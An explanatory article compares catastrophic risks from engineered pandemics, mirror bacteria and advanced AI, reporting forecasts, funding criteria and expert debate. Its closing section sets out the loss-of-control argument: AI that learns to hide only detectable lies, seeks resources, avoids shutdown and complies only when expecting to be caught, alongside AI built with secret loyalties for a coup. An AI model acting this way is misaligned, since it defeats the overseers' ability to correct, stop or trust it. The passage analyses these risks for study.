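# How catastrophic risks from biotechnology and artificial intelligence are compared and funded

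## What counts as a catastrophic risk and why these two technologies lead the list

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale. Researchers apply the term to asteroid strikes, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and some new technologies. Funders concerned with these risks most often put biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) at the top of their lists. They worry about biotechnology because someone could use it to make a pathogen worse than any in nature. They worry about AI because people could use very capable systems to do great harm, or could lose the ability to correct or stop them. Neither technology has yet caused a global catastrophe, so anyone dividing money between them has to compare the risks without a past example of either.

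### Definitions and thresholds

Researchers disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. In 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, gave only a rough range on its web page about the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It excluded an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, included one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and set no threshold in between. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, treated the higher figures as the definition.

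Forecasters need a more precise definition, because somebody must later be able to decide whether the event occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. With about 8 billion people alive, 10% is about 800 million deaths. *For the Good of the Globe* cites a World Health Organization estimate of around 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. That makes the pandemic a global catastrophe by the 2008 figures, but the deaths in those two years were only about one-fiftieth of the tournament's threshold.

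Other definitions do not use a number. Some specialists in biological risk call an event catastrophic if governments and companies could not control it even by acting together. The US Congress wrote a broader definition into law. According to the think tank AEI, that definition covers any threat that could bring down critical infrastructure or significantly harm human civilisation.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers a narrower and worse set of outcomes. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they reach and whether the victims could recover. He reserved the word "existential" for outcomes that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Extinction is an existential catastrophe, and so is a collapse with no recovery or a permanent worldwide tyranny. A world war with conventional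 weapons would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts that extinction is a useful working concept but argues that it misses cases that matter to people who study these risks.

That choice affects how biotechnology and AI compare. Bostrom listed badly designed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) both among the ways humanity could die out and among the futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but achieves only a small part of what was possible. He listed the engineered pathogen only among the causes of extinction. Widening the definition from "extinction" to "existential catastrophe" therefore adds several routes to disaster for AI but few for biotechnology, where the main addition is a collapse that survivors could not reverse.

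The numerical threshold also matters. The figures below, reported by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, are probabilities by 2100. Each is the median answer among the tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The last column is simple division.

| Source of risk | At least 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Extinction figure as a share of catastrophe figure |
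|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | about 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | about 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | about 1% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | about 9% |

Nuclear weapons look nearly twice as dangerous as AI at the 10% threshold for catastrophe, but AI looks about five times as dangerous as nuclear weapons when the threshold is extinction. The order of natural and engineered pathogens also reverses: natural ones look slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but engineered ones look more than five times as likely to cause extinction. A funder who mainly wants to prevent mass death this century would therefore start with nuclear war, while a longtermist, who gives heavy weight to effects on the far future, would start with AI.

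The forecasters finished in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and might answer the AI questions differently now. The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey, without discussion, because they feared that written arguments would spread dangerous ideas. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for AI is not directly comparable with the superforecasters' 0.38%, because his estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI and runs to 2120.

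Williams reports that every group in the tournament, including the experts, rated biological risk below both AI and nuclear weapons. If biotechnology is still near the top of funders' lists, the reason must be something other than the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

### What sets the two technologies apart

Much of the published reasoning on this point comes from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker and adviser to donors that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures still supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money.

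In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Alexander Berger explained why the organisation worried less about natural hazards than about human-made ones. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 300,000 years would have been 0.9^30, or about 4%. Humans have survived roughly that long, so the natural background risk is probably much lower. Berger acknowledged a known flaw in this argument, which is that only survivors can make it. As Bostrom had pointed out, survivors would find a long history of survival even if most planets like Earth lost their life early.

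Direct counts of natural hazards support the same conclusion without that weakness. An asteroid large enough that it could cause a global catastrophe hits Earth about once in 700,000 years, or 1 chance in 7,000 per century. NASA had by then tracked 93% of the near-Earth asteroids of that size and found none on course to hit, which reduced the chance of an impact in the coming century to about 1 in 100,000. Berger was more worried about volcanoes, and put the chance of an eruption that would ruin harvests on a large scale at under 1% per century. But nobody can prevent an eruption, and predictions are poor.

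Nobody can do this kind of counting for biotechnology or AI. Both are changing quickly, so even a complete record of the past would describe weaker versions of them. Williams's account of how the forecasters worked shows the contrast within biology. For epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, teams could draw on centuries of history, and they most often arrived at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. For most of the questions about biological weapons, forecasters found no past event that met the terms, so they started from zero. One would expect a count of zero if the danger were negligible, but also if it were serious and had only recently begun to grow.

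The two technologies also share a capacity to multiply. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made this central to his argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He pointed out that a bomb does its damage once, whereas an engineered organism or an intelligent machine could make more of itself. He also expected small groups to gain access to both technologies, because they would need knowledge rather than the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. This has proved only partly true for AI. Developers train the strongest models in enormous data centres, but anyone who has a finished model's files can copy them.

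Joy did not want to give up the benefits, and he expected genetic engineering to yield treatments for most diseases. This mix of good and bad uses makes both technologies hard to restrict and skews private spending. Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that companies at the frontier of AI and biotechnology benefit from progress immediately, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people. Left to themselves, these companies will probably spend too little on safety.

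This reasoning does not fully exclude nuclear war, which also has no worst case on record and which Berger thought could do comparable harm. He set it aside, along with most work on climate change, because other donors were already funding that work. By his rough estimate, American philanthropists were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security, and he knew of no other global catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions. These figures cover only private giving. The US government alone spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, so only foundations were neglecting the subject.

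### From the first lists to the funders

The early lists included more than two technologies. Joy's had a third, nanotechnology, by which he meant machines built on the scale of molecules. When Bostrom ranked the possible causes of extinction in 2002, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth and a genetically engineered pathogen fifth. Third was the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and that someone turns it off. Natural disease and asteroids came ninth and tenth, and he left out supervolcanoes as too unlikely to cause human extinction. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and did not claim it was precise.

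The cosmologist Martin Rees brought a similar worry to a wider public in his book *Our Final Century*. In a newspaper summary, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) warned that engineered airborne viruses could wipe out populations and that one person's malice or mistake might one day be enough. He paired "bio" with "cyber" threats, which differ from AI systems escaping control. He gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, the diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003) doubted this, because prophets had announced the end many times before and he had more faith in human ingenuity once people recognised a problem.

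In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), 25 experts write about dangers that include biological weapons, general AI, natural disasters, nuclear war and totalitarian rule. The Future of Humanity Institute's practical reason for studying these dangers together was that attention and money are scarce, so someone has to judge which danger deserves more of them.

Funders took up that question a few years later. In *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, Holden Karnofsky (2013) drew up a first list for GiveWell, which he had co-founded. He grouped biotechnology, AI and nuclear weapons under a single item, the growing power of technology to make wars, terrorism and accidents worse. He also thought human extinction within a century quite unlikely, partly because many people live in remote places and governments probably keep protected refuges. Within two years, his colleagues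 had begun to treat biosecurity and AI as separate candidates for funding. Coefficient Giving now says on its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page that biological risks from advanced technology could derail centuries of progress or even cause extinction.

People outside this circle draw up different lists. At Congress's request, RAND (2024) assessed six risks for the Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics of natural or synthetic origin, and supervolcanoes. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, from the Swedish Global Challenges Foundation, has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions and asteroids, but none on biotechnology alone. Berger observed in 2014 that most people who compared such risks had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work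 out how to do the most good with given resources. Their agreement on pairing biotechnology with AI is therefore weaker evidence for that choice than the same agreement among unconnected people would be.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Coefficient Giving compares causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how little money already goes to it, on the reasoning that early donors can fund the best projects and later donors must choose from what is left. Tractability is how much progress more money would buy.

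Lead poisoning is a good example because its scale, neglect and tractability are all fairly easy to see. Lead contributes to around 1 million deaths a year, about as many as malaria. Before 2024, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the amount spent on malaria. Lead exposure can also be reduced. After researchers found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric in 2019 and the food safety authority acted, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

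Global catastrophic risks fit the criteria less well. Berger rated them high on importance and neglectedness but low on tractability, because people have little experience with such threats and a funder would struggle to tell whether a grant had reduced one. A risk can be important even if it is improbable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered human extinction from biological weapons probably unlikely but still worth paying to prevent, because it would also eliminate all future generations. That conclusion depends heavily on how much weight a reader gives to people who do not yet exist.

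A risk can deserve the next dollar without being the largest if it is more neglected than the others. Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody had yet spent anything. In this case, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar tentatively suggests that they saw AI as underfunded and thought the next dollar would do more there.

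### The available evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the choice between biotechnology and AI:

- Arguments trace a path from some capability to a disaster, and critics can look for the missing steps.
- Past events, among them epidemics, laboratory accidents and failures of AI systems, really happened but were far smaller than the disaster in question.
- Trials measure how much an AI model helps people with a task, while model tests record how a system behaves in situations that researchers have set up.
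- Forecasts turn a person's reading of all this into a probability.
- Cost-effectiveness models combine such probabilities with guesses about how much risk a given sum would remove.
- Grant records contain the firmest numbers, but a large grant is evidence of what a funder believed and not of how large the risk is.

All six face the same difficulty: the outcome has never occurred. Bostrom observed that people learned to manage earthquakes, droughts and epidemics by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from an event that leaves no survivors. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* estimates likelihoods only where feasible.

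Waiting does not help much either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10% and another at 1%, each spreading the risk evenly over the years. The first should put the chance of no catastrophe in the next decade at about 99% and the second at about 99.9%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of who is right.

Discussion has not closed such gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Track records so far don't show whom to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the questions that had come due and found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about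 existential risk (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*).

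## How biotechnology could cause harm on a civilisational scale

A contagious disease can start from a small source and cause widespread harm, because each person who catches it can pass it on. Epidemiologists describe this spread with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one infected person infects. An outbreak grows with each round of infection if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

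If a hypothetical disease has an R of 2 and five days pass between rounds of infection, one infected person leads to 2 new cases in the first round, 4 in the second and 1,024 in the tenth. The twentieth round, 100 days after the start, brings about a million new cases. Starting with 100 infected people instead of one would bring the outbreak to that point only about a month sooner. The scale of the outbreak therefore depends much more on R than on the size of the initial release. At an R of 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one case reaches a total of only about ten cases on average.

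Growth slows as fewer people are left to infect. In the simplest standard model, people mix at random, nobody catches the disease twice and nobody changes their behaviour. The share of people who eventually catch it, z, then satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). For an R of 2, this gives about 80%, or 6.4 billion of the world's 8 billion people. If the disease killed one in eight of them, about 800 million people would die, or 10% of the world's population, which is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

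Such a disease could come from nature, a laboratory accident, a state's weapons programme or a small group of attackers. Technology developed with good intentions could also do irreversible damage.

### Natural outbreaks

Toby Ord covers most of these routes in his book *The Precipice* and is fairly reassured about natural pandemics. David Thorstad's *Exaggerating the risks* (2023) quotes Ord's chapter at length and criticises it, but the two philosophers agree on most of the history. The great plagues killed 25% to 50% of people in the regions they reached, and those societies faltered but recovered. Like Berger, Ord infers from how long humans and similar species have lasted that the natural risk of extinction is low, at no more than 0.1% per century. Thorstad adds that the fossil record contains only one confirmed case of a mammal species dying out from disease, a rat on Christmas Island.

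Modern life increases the risk from natural pandemics because people live closer together and travel more, but vaccines and public health services reduce it. Ord does not know which effect is larger. If the old risk was below 1 in 2,000 per century, it would have to be at least 20 times larger to reach 1%, which he thinks is unlikely. He thinks most of the remaining danger from natural pandemics is that civilisation collapses everywhere and survivors cannot rebuild it.

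Thorstad thinks Ord has not justified even a small probability for this. He says nobody believes that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include one existential catastrophe. A reader replied that the relevant comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill a much larger share of the people they infect. The reader is right, but the best evidence about the worst natural pandemics is still the long survival of humans and other mammals, which suggests a low probability.

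### Why an engineered pathogen might be worse

Humanity's long survival is much weaker evidence about pathogens that people have altered or made than about those that evolved naturally. Natural selection favours variants that spread to more hosts. Killing the host does not in itself help a pathogen spread and often hinders it, because people who are dead or very ill meet fewer others. Selection does not reliably make diseases mild, since a host's death does little to limit spread if it comes after transmission. But a person designing a weapon could select for lethality, which natural selection does not do. Coefficient Giving describes COVID-19 as far from a worst case and argues that advances in biotechnology and AI could make future outbreaks more severe than natural ones.

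Critics reply that a pathogen's traits depend on one another, so a change that strengthens one may weaken another. Natural selection has also acted on an enormous number of variants in real hosts, while a designer can make only a few and cannot find out how one would spread through a human population without releasing it. Thorstad cites work by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who describe the idea that synthetic biology could be used to design radically new pathogens as a myth. These obstacles make a much worse pathogen harder to produce, perhaps much harder, but they do not show that producing one is impossible. They also reflect what people can do today, while Ord's estimates run to 2100.

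### Laboratory accidents

Researchers study dangerous pathogens to prevent and treat disease, and sometimes a pathogen escapes. Ord concludes from the record of escapes that even the highest-containment laboratories are not safe enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 influenza. Thorstad replies that a pandemic on that scale would not be an existential catastrophe. He notes that the US government commissioned a report of about a thousand pages on research that gives pathogens new abilities. The largest death toll modelled in the report was 80 million, and it did not mention existential risk. That toll would be a global catastrophe by the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 figures, but it is only a tenth of the tournament's threshold.

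In August 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argued that accidents deserve more attention than they get. They wrote GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* for a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. In their view, work on AI and biology has concentrated on deliberate misuse and on biosecurity, and has paid too little attention to biosafety, the prevention of accidental harm. They give three reasons:

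- Accidents have a long and well-documented history, both in legitimate research and in secret weapons programmes.
- AI is making advanced biological work easier and drawing more people into it, so the total number of accidents may rise even if each laboratory is as careful as before.
- AI may also spread this work to what they call "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories. These people mean no harm, or have unclear intentions, but they work outside the usual safety rules or at their margins.

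Sudarshan and Hersman accept that accidents are more frequent than misuse but usually less severe. One reason to expect them to be less severe is that an accident can release only what a laboratory already has, whereas an attacker can look for something worse. The difference narrows if a laboratory holds a pathogen that could start a pandemic, because one infected worker could begin the same exponential growth as a deliberate release. For a funder concerned with the worst outcomes, the importance of accidents therefore depends on which pathogens researchers choose to make and keep.

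Many biosafety measures that help prevent accidents also hinder attackers. If a laboratory tracks its dangerous materials and restricts access to them, both theft and careless handling become less likely. Staff who report near misses may also expose work that breaks the rules. GovAI recommends that developers ask for proof of biosafety standards before giving anyone access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities. It also proposes a central register of incidents and near misses, and containment standards for automated laboratories, with conditions under which an experiment must stop. Under its proposals, insurers, investors and grantmakers would check biosafety standards too. GovAI presents these measures as a foundation for biosecurity, not a replacement, since measures against the most catastrophic misuse would still be necessary.

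### State weapons programmes

States have more money, staff and time to develop biological weapons than anyone else. An international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has banned them since the 1970s, but it has a tiny staff and no effective way to check that members comply. Two scientists writing in Think Global Health in 2025 point out that the Soviet Union and South Africa both ran secret programmes after the ban.

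Ord found no evidence that any state had tried to make a pathogen that threatened all of humanity. He worries that a government might try to make one as a deterrent so terrible that nobody would dare to attack. Thorstad objects that nuclear weapons already deter attacks and are easier to aim. A contagious weapon would probably spread back to the country that released it. Thorstad also quotes a weapons expert who judged that the Soviet programme, in about 20 years, never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

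These objections suggest that a state is unlikely to attack humanity deliberately. They apply less to accidents, because a government that wanted only a battlefield weapon or a deterrent could still lose control of a contagious pathogen. The Soviet programme had lethal accidents, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice poor safety or respond quickly to an outbreak.

### Attacks by small groups

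Unlike a state, which has a population to protect, a small group might not care who dies. Ord worries that biotechnology is becoming cheaper and easier, so more people are able to misuse it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one person in 10 million would try to kill as many people as possible. If 100,000 people had the necessary skill, the chance that at least one of them would try is about 1%. If 10 million people had it, the chance is about 63%. AI assistance could further increase the number of people with that skill.

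This calculation assumes that skilled people are as likely to want mass death as anyone else. That may be wrong, since years of scientific training could screen out many unstable people, and colleagues may notice the rest. Ord's main example of the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with chemical weapons and failed to make a working biological weapon. He says the cult sought to destroy humanity, but Thorstad denies that it had this aim. If Thorstad is right, the example shows that a group that includes scientists may attempt mass murder, but not that anyone with such resources has wanted to end humanity.

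Jefferson and colleagues also doubt that terrorists commonly seek biological weapons to cause mass casualties. They expect any attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios assume. Thorstad adds that research on amateur biology gives little support for alarm about it. Another reader of his essay answered that amateur biology could be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody could have empirical evidence of this yet. The disagreement is largely about how well the past predicts future risk. The critics have better evidence about present groups, while Ord's case depends on the work becoming much easier in future and defences not keeping up.

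### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could cause harm even if no existing pathogen were involved and nobody intended it. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA with right-handed sugars and its proteins with left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

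In December 2024, 38 researchers argued in *Science* against pursuing mirror organisms at all, because of the risk of untreatable infections and irreversible damage to ecosystems (Stanford, 2024). Two of them explained the reasoning in Think Global Health. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or clear mirror bacteria. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably have trouble with mirror bacteria for the same reason. A population that grew in the environment could then keep infecting people, animals and perhaps plants, and each infection would give it a new chance to spread.

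Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes scientists who wrote that they "cannot rule out" a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and causing widespread deadly infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Some of them had spent years working towards the technology. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting ideas that the US National Science Foundation could fund. Mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million for such work that year, and that public funders in China and Europe also supported mirror biology.

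Researchers wanted to make mirror cells to learn how life began and how to build cells, and to produce drugs that would last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* (2026) describes how early enthusiasts also imagined a separate industrial biology that would neither catch infections nor affect other life. This isolation from ordinary biology later became the reason to fear mirror cells. The case for making them has also weakened. The chemist Jack Szostak says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that chemists can now make mirror molecules without mirror cells, so the main reason left to make the cells is the challenge.

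In 1992, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that ordinary life would be unable to attack an escaped mirror organism. Few biologists took this seriously, because the technology seemed remote. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the 2019 workshop, told Ornes that nobody there specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Chemists and biologists also did not know how far each other's fields had advanced.

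Concern about mirror life spread partly through philanthropy. In 2019, Coefficient Giving began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt at MIT, including work on mirror life. In 2022, Esvelt told the Stanford microbiologist David Relman about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman hoped so too and consulted other specialists, and a growing group then asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was at first unconcerned because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps of the immune response, because immune cells might not detect the bacteria.

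GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that mainstream public funders paid for the early research, while philanthropies with links to longtermism have supported the more recent warnings. That is a reason to look for independent support for the warnings. Some comes from scientists such as Kate Adamala, who shared the 2019 grant and later opposed its goal, but their opinions cannot replace experiments.

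Since the warning, scientists and funders have agreed on restraint but not on binding rules:

- The two scientists writing in 2025 knew of no one who still had the long-term goal of making mirror life.
- After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
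- Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for work that leads to a mirror microorganism.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Ireland saw no sign in February 2026 that one was coming.
- In March 2026, the advisers behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear red lines and suggested a global forum to set them.

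Voluntary restraint works only while everyone able to do the research takes part. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends that the United States involve China and other scientific powers, and warns that an agreement among allies alone could provoke a race.

Some scientists think the danger of mirror life is exaggerated. One expert in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) did not take it seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making such an organism. Another, the materials scientist Richard Robinson, said nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be viable or competitive outside controlled conditions. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules,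 worries that a broad moratorium would block useful medical research. Supporters of the warning also want research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because a molecule cannot reproduce, but the two sides disagree about where research should stop.

The technology is still distant, which is a reason not to panic, but there is a case for agreeing on limits now, while few people have a stake in the work. The doubts about the biology matter more. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence on immunity is less certain. Some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, told Ireland that scientists could use modest laboratory work to check how immune systems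 respond. His centre has proposed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making mirror life. Researchers can therefore test part of the argument before the danger exists, which is rarely possible with a global catastrophic risk.

### Whether a pandemic could cause extinction

A disease that spreads only between people is unlikely to infect everyone. In the simple model, even if nobody tries to stop the spread, an R of 2 leaves about 1.6 billion people uninfected, and an R of 5 leaves about 56 million, or 0.7% of the world's population. Even if such a disease killed everyone who caught it, there would be thousands of times more survivors than the 5,000 that the tournament used as its threshold for extinction.

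Real populations would probably do better than this, because they do not mix at random. Some people live on islands or in remote settlements, and others could isolate themselves once they heard of the outbreak. People also change their behaviour, and with an R of 2, an outbreak starts to shrink once they cut transmission by more than half. Thorstad cites an estimate that restrictions in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei may have cut cases there 67-fold by the end of February 2020, before any vaccine existed. A deadlier disease would give people more reason to cooperate, though the workers who supply food, water and power might also stay at home.

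A pandemic could still cause an existential catastrophe if civilisation collapsed and never recovered. The historical plagues are some evidence against this, and Ord thinks civilisation would probably survive similar death rates even if they were global. But those plagues were regional, so survivors could trade with and learn from places that had escaped. After a worldwide collapse, no such places would exist. Nobody knows how much this would slow recovery, or whether it could prevent recovery altogether.

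If the warning is right, mirror bacteria would avoid several of these limits. They could grow in the environment without human hosts, so they would not die out when people kept apart, and a remote island would be safe only until they reached it. They might also damage the crops and ecosystems that survivors needed. This makes them a more plausible cause of extinction than an ordinary contagious disease, but no one has made mirror bacteria, and the argument depends on untested assumptions about them.

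Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100. Thorstad's main complaint is that Ord supports this figure with facts that sceptics already accept, such as laboratory escapes and past weapons programmes, but never shows how they lead to a disaster so much larger than any on record. The complaint is fair about extinction. The case for a global catastrophe requires much less evidence, because a contagious pathogen with a high death rate could kill hundreds of millions of people if the response were slow, without coming close to killing everyone. A funder who gives little weight to future generations can therefore still support much of the same work, because a pandemic could kill so many people this century.

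## How advanced AI could cause harm on a civilisational scale

Advanced AI could cause harm through several mechanisms, whereas a pandemic, whatever its origin, harms people by infecting them. People could misuse AI, a small group could use it to seize power, AI systems could escape human control, or institutions could hand over so many decisions to AI that people gradually lost their influence. In *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026), George Rosenfeld lists misuse, extreme concentration of power and AI takeover as the main risks his team works on. He is deputy director for global catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, and his remit covers both its AI and biosecurity funds.

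### Misuse by people

Someone who already wants to cause mass harm could use AI as a skilled assistant. Rosenfeld's example is an engineered pandemic that would be much harder or impossible to create without powerful AI. Most of the doubts about engineered pandemics apply to this route too.

People can misuse an AI system that follows their instructions, even if it has no goals of its own. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious users, but it cannot recall the model once people have copied its files. Misuse also complicates comparisons between AI and biotechnology, because a forecaster could count an AI-assisted pandemic under either, and separate estimates of the two risks might both include it.

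### Seizure of power by a small group

Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI more broadly capable than humans could remove this check, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy. Military and government leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that other people later rely on, such as military robots. Rosenfeld adds that a few people might gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities.

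The danger of an AI-enabled coup depends on armies and governments relying heavily on AI, and on nobody else having comparable systems to resist with. Laws could reduce the danger by requiring several people to approve important commands. Better alignment, meaning a closer match between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend, would not help by itself, because a coup leader could use a perfectly obedient system. A coup that killed few people would fall outside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's definition of a catastrophe, although a permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

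### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs neither a coup nor a sudden jump in AI capability. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work.

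If AI did people's work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Most income would no longer go to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. People might also stop learning skills that they expected AI to take over, and so depend on it sooner.

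In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous through investments or government payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. Because no single system or event causes the harm, preventing it would depend more on how society adopts AI and provides for people than on the design of any one model.

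The milder outcome is easier to believe than the worse one, because people would still have votes and property when the change began and could use them to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic, political and cultural pressures would reinforce one another, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress by causing unrest or a collapse in demand.

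### The argument for loss of control

Much of the research on AI and existential risk concerns systems that act against their developers' intentions and that nobody can stop. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined this argument step by step for Coefficient Giving. A simple version has five premises:

1. AI systems become better than the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and hacking. The human brain is unlikely to be an upper limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run about ten million times faster. Rosenfeld cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, which found that the length of software task AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps every four months since. The weak point is the link between ability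 and power. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, but human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge.

2. The systems pursue goals. They make plans using a model of the world, and can work out what would happen if they had more computing power or if someone tried to switch them off. Developers have a commercial reason to build planners because many valuable tasks need planning, and the ability may also emerge in training without anyone intending it. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need it, so an economy of specialised tools is possible. That looked more likely in 2021 than it did by early 2026, when AI agents could often handle software projects that take skilled people several hours.

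3. The systems' goals differ from what people intended. Developers select systems that do well on measurable tests, but they do not directly set the resulting goals or fully understand them. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies that they can detect. On the other hand, a system does not need perfect goals to be safe. It only has to behave acceptably in the situations it actually meets, and Carlsmith thinks that training strongly against visible misconduct might achieve much of this.

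4. Those goals favour gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Money and computing power help with almost any goal, and a system cannot finish its task if someone has switched it off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. The incentive is weaker for a system with a short task and few options, and a system that expects people to catch it has a reason to comply.

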